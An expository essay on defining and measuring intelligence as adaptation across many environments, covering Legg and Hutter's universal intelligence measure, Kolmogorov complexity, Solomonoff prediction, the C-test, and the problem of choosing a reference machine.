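# Intelligence as Adaptation to a Wide Range of Environments

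## The definition and the terms it uses

One of the broadest definitions of intelligence in use is the ability to adapt to a wide range of environments. The definition isn't tied to any species, school subject or particular mental skill, so in principle it can be used to compare a person, a dog, a chess program and a robot. Psychologists supplied the idea of adaptation early in the twentieth century. Computer scientists took it up and gave it a mathematical form in the 2000s, when they wanted a notion of intelligence that would fit machines with senses and bodies quite unlike human ones. Earlier mathematical work had mostly dealt with the narrower skill of induction, which means finding the pattern in data and predicting what comes next.

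### How the wording came about

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators on what intelligence is. Adaptation was a prominent answer, but they did not agree on it. According to a reference article from EBSCO, most of them named one or more specific abilities, such as abstract thinking, while others appealed to adapting or learning. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, summarise the same symposium as stressing the ability to learn and to adapt.

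This answer also had a known weakness. The psychologist William Stern had already defined intelligence as general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life, and in the symposium Lewis Terman repeated Ernst Meumann's objection that Stern's definition gives no way to judge the value of different kinds of adaptation. Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defined intellect without reference to adaptation, as the capacity to respond well, judged "from the point of view of truth or fact".

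In 1921, two contributors to *Intelligence and Its Measurement* refined the idea of adaptation to include learning, novelty and breadth. Colvin thought "mental adaptability to environment" was too broad, because ants, bees and wasps fit their surroundings almost entirely by instinct. He therefore held that an individual has intelligence insofar as he has learned, or can learn, to adjust to his environment. Rudolf Pintner wrote of adapting adequately to "relatively new situations in life" and of getting along well in all sorts of situations.

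Colvin's worry about instinct still matters, because biologists use the word "adaptation" for the way natural selection fits a species to its surroundings over generations. Sternberg (2019) points out in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* that cockroaches are highly adaptive in that sense, having lasted some 300 million years, yet few people would rank them among the more intelligent species. Sternberg therefore also counts changing one's environment, and choosing a new one, as adaptation. In the definition traced here, adaptation happens within a single life, when an agent improves its behaviour through experience in an environment it did not know beforehand.

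The phrase "wide range of environments" came later. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions, two of which come very close to the modern one. The artificial intelligence researcher David Fogel wrote in 1995 of systems that generate "adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments". In a 2003 interview, the psychologist D. K. Simonton described a group of mental capacities, including memory and problem solving, that together produce "successful adaptation to a wide range of environments".

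Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who worked on the theory of learning machines at the IDSIA institute near Lugano, wanted a definition of intelligence they could express mathematically. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), they defined it as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they dropped the word "general" and explained how they had drawn the rest from what ten expert definitions, including Colvin's, Pintner's and Simonton's, had in common. All ten involve an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most mention success or profit, which implies a goal, and the emphasis on learning implies that the individual does not fully know its environment in advance.

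Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out reasoning, planning and abstract thought, which appear in many other definitions. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones an agent has. They also say they picked the ten definitions for their similar perspective, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence of a consensus than it may seem.

The phrase "the ability to adapt to a wide range of environments" comes from *Measuring universal intelligence* by the computer scientists Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), who credit Legg and Hutter's formula with capturing this ability. An agent could achieve its goals without adapting if its makers had built in the right response to every situation. Legg and Hutter regard learning and adaptation as implicit in their definition, since these enable an agent to succeed across many environments. Later definitions differ in how they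 treat the speed and efficiency of learning. Mentioning goals also partly answers Meumann's objection, because one adaptation is then better than another if it brings the agent closer to its goal.

### Agents, environments and rewards

To make the definition precise, Legg and Hutter use a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with, and it returns an *observation* and a *reward* after each action. The framework doesn't specify how either works internally.

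The reward gives the agent a way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single one, and explaining it in words works for people but not for a dog or a program without language. Animal trainers use food instead, and Legg and Hutter use a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. Every agent then has the same goal in the narrow sense of collecting as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever the environment rewards, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. A drawback well known from work with animals is that a poor score may mean either that the subject could not do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

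They illustrate these terms with the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads (0, 1 or 2) before they settle. The player keeps both coins if the guess is correct and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is 1 dollar or 0.

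With fair coins the best policy is to guess 1 every time. That needs no learning at all, provided the player knows that the coins are fair. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads four times in five. The chances of being right are then very different:

| Guess | Fair coins | Coins that land heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 25% | 4% |
| 1 head | 50% | 32% |
| 2 heads | 25% | 64% |

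A player who keeps guessing 1 now earns 32 cents a round on average. One who tracks the results, notices the bias and switches to 2 earns 64 cents. Switching earns more whenever each coin's chance of heads exceeds two thirds. This is a very simple case of adaptation, and it shows why we learn so little about an agent from a single environment, since with fair coins both players can earn the same amount.

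Legg and Hutter write the interaction as a history, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on, where *o* is an observation, *r* a reward and *a* an action. The agent, π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that does the same for each possible next pair of observation and reward. In the game with fair coins, μ gives a reward of 1 with probability ¼ after a guess of 2. The player's strategy is π, which can use the history by keeping count or ignore it by always guessing 1.

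The Two Coins Game is a *passive* environment because the player's guess decides whether the player gets paid but doesn't affect how the coins fall. In another example, from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, a ball appears at random in one of three cells, and a chimpanzee earns a banana by pressing the button that matches the cell. A chimpanzee that presses at random gets a banana a third of the time, and one that has learned the rule gets one every time, but neither can affect where the ball appears next.

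In an *active* environment, actions also change what the agent observes next. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) uses chess as its example, since every move alters the position the player faces next. Its passive examples are predicting the movements of the planets and predicting the stock market, though the latter is passive only for someone not rich enough to move prices. The same task can therefore be passive for one agent and active for another. The difference matters for learning because a wrong prediction about a planet doesn't affect later ones, whereas a bad move in chess can spoil the rest of the game.

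### Simple explanations and short programs

An agent in an unknown environment can rely only on its history, and many hypotheses will fit any history. Legg and Hutter use the standard solution, *Occam's razor*, which is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that agrees with the data. For example, someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will continue it with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where *k* is the position in the series, also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its fifth value is 58. Both continuations are consistent with the four numbers. An intelligence test marks 10 as correct, so in effect it tests the use of Occam's razor.

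A reasonable agent can fail even when it uses Occam's razor well. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty 10-dollar notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "yes", but a "yes" to that note gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if they sometimes fail. A measure of intelligence should therefore reward good use of the razor on average over many environments.

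All this requires a measure of how simple a hypothesis is. The usual mathematical measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can produce it by repeating "print 0" a trillion times. A long string with no pattern, such as one beginning 111010110000010, generally can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. Most strings are like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

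The same measure of complexity applies to environments, because one can write the rule that governs an environment as a program. In the Two Coins Game, a long record of fair tosses is irregular and has high complexity, but the environment itself has low complexity because its rule ("each coin lands heads with probability one half") is short. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure uses this kind of complexity to give simple environments more weight than complex ones.

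The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and the computer or programming language used to measure it is called the *reference machine*. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of the string 1010101010101010, whose complexity relative to Lisp is the length of the shortest Lisp program that prints it. Another language might have a one-letter command for that string, and the string's complexity relative to that language would be tiny. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other by using a translator of fixed length, so changing the reference machine changes a string's complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. This constant hardly matters for a string of a million bits, but it can dominate the measured complexity of a string of sixteen bits.

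### A definition and a test

Kolmogorov complexity is also awkward to use because no program can compute it for every string. To find the shortest program for a string, one would have to run all the shorter candidates and see what they print. Some of them run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. So nobody can calculate an agent's exact score under any definition of intelligence that relies on Kolmogorov complexity.

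Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition of intelligence, not a test of it, and compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random when it has no significant regularity, or equivalently when no program can compress it significantly. This definition is exact, but nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. Failing any one of them reveals a pattern, but a sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern that the tests missed. The digits of π, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention in a different context, look random even though a short program can generate them.

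Legg and Hutter recommend stating the ideal as cleanly as possible and then looking for better tests of it. If randomness were defined as whatever passes the tests for it, they argue, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes every test, and we would have to call it random. The psychologist Edwin Boring took the opposite approach to intelligence in 1923, when he said that it is what intelligence tests measure. By his definition, a machine built solely to answer the test questions would be intelligent.

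Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree that a definition does not by itself provide a means of measurement, but they hold that a general and formally well-grounded test does provide a definition. In a 2010 table of definitions and tests, they listed Legg and Hutter's measure as the definition for active environments and put a question mark in the space for the corresponding test.

The comparison with randomness makes this definition of intelligence look slightly less arbitrary than it is. Whether an infinite sequence is random does not depend on the reference machine, because changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, which makes no difference over an infinite sequence. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher, and that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the right machine. An *objective test* is one whose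 score depends neither on a judge's opinion nor on arbitrary choices by its designer. Anyone who wants to build such a test from this definition has to approximate a quantity that no program can compute and justify the choice of reference machine.

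## Inductive skill and why it may not be enough

Before Legg and Hutter proposed their measure, several researchers had tried to define intelligence by induction alone. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado described intelligence as "the ability of explanatory compression", meaning the ability to find a short explanation for a body of data.

Ordinary intelligence tests already lean toward measuring inductive skill. In Raven's progressive matrices, a test that uses shapes instead of words, the subject sees a short sequence of figures and picks the figure that continues it. The simplest pattern gives the correct answer, as with the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Legg and Hutter point out that the subject therefore has to compare explanations as well as find them. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) list rote learning, deduction and induction as traits that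 seem necessary for human intelligence, and rank induction as perhaps the most important. They argue that Newton, Darwin and Einstein appear on everyone's list of great minds mainly because each inferred a general theory from observations.

### Predicting with short programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, worked out how an ideal predictor would apply Occam's razor. The predictor uses every program that reproduces the observations so far. Each program of length *l* bits has the weight 2⁻ˡ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a candidate for the next symbol is the combined weight of the programs that output it next, divided by the total weight for all candidates.

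Suppose, to keep the sums small, that only three programs reproduce a certain string of bits:

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 78% | 1 |
| B | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 20% | 0 |
| C | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 2% | 1 |

The prediction is a 1, with a probability of about 80%. If a 0 turns up instead, programs A and C no longer fit the data, so B takes all the weight. The predictor starts with a preference for short programs and learns only by discarding programs that don't fit the data.

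In reality, infinitely many programs fit any string, and no program can compute the full sum, for the same reason that none can compute Kolmogorov complexity. As an ideal, though, the method is very strong. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe it as eventually discovering any regularity in the data that a program can express.

They also distinguish prediction from induction in the strict sense, which means picking out the single most plausible theory. Physics has several competing theories, from Ptolemy's to Einstein's, and a weighted average of their forecasts may predict well, but it doesn't explain anything. Many writers use "prediction" and "induction" as synonyms, and the difference rarely matters for a test that only requires predicting the next item.

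### Why good prediction amounts to good compression

Anyone with a predictor that assigns probabilities can use it to compress data. If the predictor gave probability *p* to the symbol that then appears, a suitable code can record that symbol in −log₂ *p* bits, so more probable symbols take fewer bits.

One of the biased coins in the Two Coins Game lands heads four times in five. A predictor that has learned the bias gives heads a probability of 80%, so each head takes 0.32 bits and each tail 2.32. A thousand tosses then take about 722 bits on average. A predictor that treats the coin as fair needs one bit per toss, or 1,000 bits in total. The 278 bits saved measure how much the first predictor has learned about the coin.

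Conversely, a good compressor can be used to predict the next symbol by adding each possible symbol to the record so far, compressing each version, and choosing the symbol that gives the shortest result.

Dowe's own work uses a form of this idea called Minimum Message Length, which Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced in 1968. The message has two parts, a theory followed by the data encoded with the help of that theory, and the best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest. If it takes 8 bits to state the coin's bias, stating it shortens the message for a thousand tosses, since 8 + 722 is well under 1,000. For ten tosses with eight heads, stating the bias makes the message longer, since 8 + 7.2 is more than 10, so ten tosses are too few to justify the theory that the coin is biased.

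A benchmark for compressing large texts has since grown into a contest, the Hutter Prize, whose full name is the Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge.

Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hajek used compression to answer an objection to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge who questions it by text can't tell it from a person. John Searle had argued that someone with no Chinese could give sensible written answers in Chinese by following a rule book, so a good performance would not prove understanding. In 1997 and 1998 Dowe and Hajek proposed that the machine should also have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain". This would rule out a vast list of stored replies, even one that fooled every judge, but allow a short program, which could produce the same replies only by exploiting regularities in the subject. Dowe and Hajek called their test non-behavioural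 because the extra requirement concerns how the machine is built, though the test still needs a human judge for the conversation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, remarked that few researchers even knew of alternatives to the Turing test and its derivatives.

### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo developed such an alternative in the late 1990s. The C-test (C for comprehension) looks like the part of an IQ test in which one continues a series of letters. A computer generates the series, and a formula, instead of a psychologist, sets their difficulty. These are three of its items:

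| Series | Difficulty | Answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j | 9 | m | Go forward three letters each time |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x | 12 | g | Alternate between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g |
| c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | 14 | d | Go back two, forward one, repeat the letter, go forward two |

(The third series fits its rule from the fourth letter on. The opening would fit too with a second b after the first, which was probably lost in printing.)

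The difficulty is a variant of Kolmogorov complexity due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which also counts running time. Levin's Kt for a string *x* is the smallest value, over all programs that produce *x*, of

length of the program in bits + log₂ (number of steps it runs).

Doubling the running time therefore raises the score by as much as adding one bit to the program. A 20-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores 40, and a 30-bit program that produces the same string in 32 steps scores 35, so the longer program has the better, lower score. Time is measured in computation steps, not seconds, so a faster computer doesn't make a series easier.

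Counting time also deals with the endlessly running programs that make Kolmogorov complexity uncomputable. Once any program for the string is known, the search can use its Kt score as a limit and drop any other program that has run long enough for its own score to exceed it.

In an ordinary IQ test, the difficulty of a question depends on how many people get it wrong. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, stresses that the difficulty of a C-test series is intrinsic, so one can set it before any person or machine has attempted the series.

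The generator keeps a series only if, among the patterns that account for every letter without exception, one is clearly the simplest. Without this condition the answer key would be arbitrary. Suppose two programs fit a series, one of 9 bits and one of 10. By Solomonoff's weights the first is only twice as likely as the second, and a subject who gave the second answer would hardly have made a mistake. Another reference machine could even reverse the order. If the second program instead takes 19 bits, the first is 1,024 times as likely, and a change of machine reverses the order only if it changes the difference in length by more than ten bits. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the condition reduces both problems to a minimum without completely solving them.

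In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) scores a subject by multiplying the fraction of series continued correctly at each difficulty *h* by *hᵉ*, then adding up the results over all difficulties. When the exponent *e* is 0, every difficulty counts equally. A subject who solves three of four series at difficulty 9 and one of four at difficulty 12 scores 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 if *e* is 0, and 9 × 0.75 + 12 × 0.25 = 9.75 if *e* is 1. Setting *e* to 1 gives more credit for hard series, but the theory of complexity doesn't determine which setting is right, so the designer has to choose.

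Hernández-Orallo gave people the test along with a conventional IQ test. Their success fell as the computed difficulty rose from 7 to 14, and those who did well on one test tended to do well on the other. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call this correlation high but give no coefficient, and *AI Evaluation* calls the results preliminary. The first finding is perhaps more striking, since the formula for difficulty contains nothing about human minds. The second suggests that a test built from the theory of computation can rank people much as psychologists' tests do. But this evidence covers only people, in whom many mental skills go together, so a test of one can stand in for the others. The same may not hold for machines.

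### A program that passes IQ tests

Hernández-Orallo planned to give the C-test to machines next. Then, in 2003, Pritika Sanghi and Dowe showed how little it takes for a machine to do well on IQ tests. They wrote a program of about 960 lines in the language Perl. It searches a question for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to decide which type of question it is, and then applies a fixed procedure for that type. For number series it checks a few familiar kinds, including arithmetic and geometric progressions and the Fibonacci series. For word puzzles like "wi..nt", where two letters must end one word and begin another, it tries everything in a word list. (The answer might be "se", but "re" and "de" fit just as well, which is the sort of ambiguity that the C-test's generator excludes.)

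The program handled only a few of the nine common question types that Sanghi and Dowe identified. They retyped most questions into a form it could read, and where it could not take in a question at all, such as one with pictures, they credited it with the average score for guessing. Its results on twelve tests were as follows:

| Test | Program's IQ score |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
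| A.C.E. | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 |

The average is close to the human norm of 100, but no typical person has a profile like this. The program did well on tests of mathematics and pattern recognition and badly on those needing general knowledge or an understanding of language. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the program exploited the small number of formats used for most IQ questions. Sanghi and Dowe also note that the questions in an IQ test don't depend on earlier answers, whereas a judge in a Turing test can follow up on a weak reply.

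Eight years later, apparently unaware of this program, Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged the makers of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson to let it take IQ tests. His challenge had two levels, and programmers could see the types of test in advance only at the first. Only a computer that passed the second "could be said to be truly intelligent". By this standard, Sanghi and Dowe's program had reached only the first level.

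According to *AI Evaluation*, the 2003 result dashed the hope that the C-test could measure general intelligence in machines, but it's not obvious that it should have. The program behind that result took IQ tests, not the C-test, and its scores came from handling question types that its authors had studied. A C-test generator can produce series that follow no familiar type.

A stronger objection to the C-test is that a program could do well on it without comprehension. Levin also described a search that tries programs in order of length and running time together, and it finds the solution in on the order of 2^Kt steps. If the difficulties count bits, as the definition of Kt implies, a series of difficulty 14 needs some 16,000 steps, which is trivial for any computer. Someone who knew the test's reference machine could therefore write a short program that solves every series people can solve,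 without anything we would call comprehension. A defender of induction can reply that such a program does have inductive skill, if only at low difficulties. At difficulty 60 the same search would take about a billion billion steps, so an agent that succeeded there would need something better than exhaustive search. This seems right, but even a very good solver of letter series could be useless at everything else.

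### From passive to active environments

A letter series is a passive environment, because the subject's answer has no effect on the letters. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue from this that a test of intelligence must go further. One can set out the argument in four premises:

1. In an active environment, an agent needs inductive skill to model what happens and planning to turn the model into good actions.
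2. It also needs perception, selective attention and memory.
3. An agent can score well on the C-test without having all of these.
4. Intelligence includes success in active environments.

It follows that inductive skill of the kind the C-test measures is not enough for intelligence, though it may still be necessary.

A Rubik's cube supports the first premise. Anyone can learn within minutes what each turn does, and can then predict the result of any turn with certainty. There's nothing left to discover by induction, yet most people at this stage can't solve the cube. They lack a way to choose a sequence of turns whose value appears only at the end. Searching for that sequence is the hard part, although a defender of induction could answer that planning is just prediction plus a search through possible actions, which is roughly how Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works.

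The second premise is too strong if it means that every active environment requires all three abilities. Noughts and crosses shows the whole position at every move, so remembering earlier moves doesn't help. But an agent that must cope with a wide range of environments will meet some that hide part of the situation and others that include a lot of irrelevant detail.

As for the third premise, a C-test item requires little perception and no planning. The letters are clean, separate and all relevant, they stay on the page while the subject thinks, and the item ends after one answer. The test still requires the other abilities to some extent, since the second item in the table above requires the subject to separate two interleaved series and keep track of both.

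Defenders of induction have a good reply, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves set out. Induction requires memory, to store observations and models and retrieve them when they match. It also requires deduction, to check whether a model is consistent with the observations and with other models. A test of induction therefore tests these abilities indirectly. Many who take this line concede that induction may not be the only factor in intelligence, but hold that it "brings the greatest accolades". The reply only partly fills the gap in the third premise, because it does not cover planning. The point about accolades shows only that we admire great feats of induction, which may also depend on other abilities. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also mention an objection from the opposite side, that some people we commonly consider intelligent excel only at specific abilities.

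The fourth premise is a decision about what the word "intelligence" should cover. Reserving it for induction and calling the rest competence would make it hard to compare a dog with a robot, since neither spends much time completing series. Such comparisons were a major reason for wanting a general definition.

Dowe and Hajek held that inductive ability is necessary for intelligence, but left open whether it is sufficient. Hernández-Orallo sketched an interactive C-test early on, for subjects that can't read instructions. The examiner would present the exercises one at a time and give the correct answer after each guess, though "rewards and penalties could be used instead". Even with rewards, the environment remains passive, because a guess doesn't change the next exercise.

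The C-test's way of setting difficulty does not carry over to active environments either. In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo observes that the task and the solution in a letter series are the same thing, the program that generates the letters. In an active environment they can differ. For example, a machine might have thousands of lights that flash according to a very complicated rule, and a button that always delivers the full reward. An agent only has to press the button, so it doesn't need the inductive skill to find the pattern in the lights. Hernández-Orallo therefore proposes to measure the difficulty of an active task by the simplest *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that achieves an acceptable result.

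### What language models add

The argument from active environments counts more clearly against the C-test than against induction in general. The C-test's letter series are passive, but they are also short and simple, and a passive environment can be arbitrarily complex. For example, someone predicting a grandmaster's moves from the record of a game has no effect on the game, but would struggle to predict them well without working out what the grandmaster is planning.

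Language models are the largest test of this possibility so far. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text to assign a high probability to each next word or piece of a word. This minimises the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, so the training is compression in the sense described above. It is also passive, because the predictions don't change the text. After this stage, the models can answer questions, translate and write programs, although nobody has trained them separately on each of these tasks. This supports the inductive view, since predicting sufficiently varied data evidently requires many other skills.

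It is harder to say how much of this success is induction in Solomonoff's sense. A model that has read a large part of the internet may have seen a test question, or one much like it, during training, and Sanghi and Dowe's program shows how well a system with no general ability can do when the questions are of a familiar kind. Partly for this reason, *SuperARC*, a test published in 2026 by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, returns to the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference. It avoids questions with answers that people expect, and assesses leading models on compressed modelling and recursive prediction, with problems of increasing complexity. The test is meant to examine claims of general intelligence and superintelligence. Its foundations derive from the C-test, and it gives inductive skill much the same central place that Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado gave it in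 1998.

The models people use in 2026 are not a clean test of the inductive view. After training them on text, developers usually train them further with rewards, often on tasks where the model acts and then has to deal with the consequences. Many products also add stored notes and tools. When such a system does a long task well, part of its ability comes from prediction and part from training in active environments, and its performance doesn't show how much each contributed.

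## Measuring success across all environments

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's success only by the reward it collects, so they don't have to settle how much of that success comes from prediction and how much from planning. They add up the reward the agent can expect in each computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight.

### Reward in a single environment

An agent receives a reward after every action, and early rewards may trade off against later ones. Legg and Hutter compare a quick agent, which soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, with an explorer, which averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1 per round. The quick agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000.

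The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor such as 0.95 for every round of delay. With that factor, an agent plans about 20 rounds ahead. Whatever the factor, some tasks require planning further ahead, just as looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with no such factor to choose, so they allow only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent lives. The value of an agent π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is then the agent's expected total reward there.

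Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapt their ball-and-buttons game to this limit. A correct press earns ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, and so on. A robot that always presses the same button is right a third of the time, so its value is ⅓. A robot that never errs has a value of 1. One that presses at random for three rounds while it works out the rule, and never errs afterwards, has a value of only 0.42, because those three rounds carry seven eighths of the total reward. The preference for early rewards remains, but it is now part of the environments. Hibbard (2008) points out an odd result in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, which is that a lucky early choice in a simple environment may add more to an agent's score than good choices in a very difficult one.

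### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every computable environment whose reward stays within the limit. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward from the history, so random environments such as the Two Coins Game qualify. Without this restriction, the class would include environments that have no finite description, and most of its members would have no structure for an agent to learn. The restriction excludes little of importance if Legg and Hutter are right that every known law of physics is computable.

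There are still infinitely many environments, and they can't all have the same weight, since any equal positive weight would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter use Solomonoff's weights, with environments in place of strings, so an environment of complexity K has the weight 2^(−K). On the kind of reference machine they use, no complete program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that all the weights together come to at most 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

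Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The result is a number between 0 and 1. No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does and others never give any. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which plans with these same weights, gets the highest possible score.

### Why simplicity sets the weight

The measure gives the most weight to the simplest environments. This doesn't contradict the usual practice of giving more marks for harder exam questions, because a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, in which the reward is always the maximum. The shortest program that computes it is long, but an agent can get a perfect score by doing nothing. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult when its simplest good solution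 is complex, and Hernández-Orallo later used this idea to grade active tasks.

Legg and Hutter don't weight environments by difficulty because they want a measure that favours agents who use Occam's razor. The razor ranks guesses about an unknown environment by how simply they describe it, not by how simple a good policy would be. It therefore helps on average only if simple environments count for more. A complex environment that always gives reward does no harm in such a measure, since it adds the same small amount to every agent's score and can't change their order.

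Hibbard doubts that Occam's razor justifies giving simpler environments more weight. The razor favours short answers, but the programs in this measure serve as questions, and longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard also recognises that weight can't keep rising with complexity. Infinitely many environments share a finite total, so the weights must eventually approach zero, though a designer can choose where they peak. In practice, the steep fall causes trouble because a few very simple environments carry most of the weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the razor as a reason for the weights.

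### An example with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits. A generalist earns half the available reward in each, while a specialist earns all of it in the most complex environment and none in the other two. The last two columns show the results on a second reference machine, where the shortest programs for the same environments have different lengths.

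| Environment | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward | Complexity and weight, first machine | Complexity and weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 6 bits, 1/64 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 4 bits, 1/16 | 7 bits, 1/128 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 8 bits, 1/256 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

On the first machine the generalist scores 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/256) = 0.158, and the specialist scores 1/256, or 0.004. This is the result Legg and Hutter want, since the specialist's success is too narrow to count for much. On the second machine the specialist wins by 0.50 to 0.26, even though the agents' behaviour and the environments are the same, because that machine has a very short program for environment C.

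By the invariance theorem, switching machines can change an environment's Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a translator between them. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity. In the example, environment C became 7 bits simpler, which multiplied its weight, and the specialist's score, by 2⁷ = 128. An interpreter for a real programming language takes thousands of bits, and a bound of 2 to the power of several thousand is too loose to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also acknowledges that changing the machine alters weights of this kind by a bounded factor, but that the bound grows exponentially with the length of the translator.

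### Rigged machines

Hibbard proved that anyone can arrange such a reversal. For any environment and any small positive number ε, there is a universal machine on which that environment has a weight of one half and all the others together have less than ε. On one such machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, and every other working program consists of, say, eleven zeros followed by a program for an ordinary machine. The new machine can still compute everything the ordinary one can, but the programs for all other environments are eleven bits longer, so together those environments weigh less than a thousandth. If the chosen environment is chess, the measure is in effect a chess test. Hibbard concludes, both there and in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), that the measure is biased unless one constrains the reference machine.

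Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show the extent of the problem by studying what happens when AIXI plans with the weights of one machine and the examiner uses those of another. Their version of the measure discounts rewards instead of capping their total, but is otherwise much the same.

Leike and Hutter's main construction starts from any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing". They define an environment that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever, which they call hell, once it does anything else. They then construct weights that give this threatening environment ½ and the usual mixture only ε/2. Under these weights, AIXI does nothing as long as it expects at least ε reward from continuing, because any other action probably leads to hell. It never discovers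 its mistake, because while it does nothing, the threatening environment and the usual mixture produce the same observations with the same probabilities.

An AIXI built with such weights can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. An ordinary AIXI scores no more than ε on a measure rigged so that its first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the full reward. For any computable policy, there is also a machine on which it comes within ε of the top score, so even a policy of doing nothing can rank as almost the most intelligent. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective".

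These results concern the worst case, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. Nobody would choose such a machine by accident, but the results still rule out any defence of the measure that treats all universal machines as equally good.

### Does the choice wash out?

Researchers who use Kolmogorov complexity have long answered worries about the reference machine by arguing that its effect disappears with enough data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. The shortest continuation is more zeros on a natural machine, but a switch to ones on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine. The two predictors disagree at first, but their predictions provably converge as the data accumulate. Leike and Hutter agree that this reply works for prediction. Changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions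 on any computable string of bits by at most a constant.

The reply fails for agents that act, because they may never collect the data. A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed right, but an agent that believes a door leads to disaster doesn't open it, and so keeps its belief. Leike and Hutter mention a way to make agents explore enough to overcome their initial bias, but this requires them to try actions they know are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

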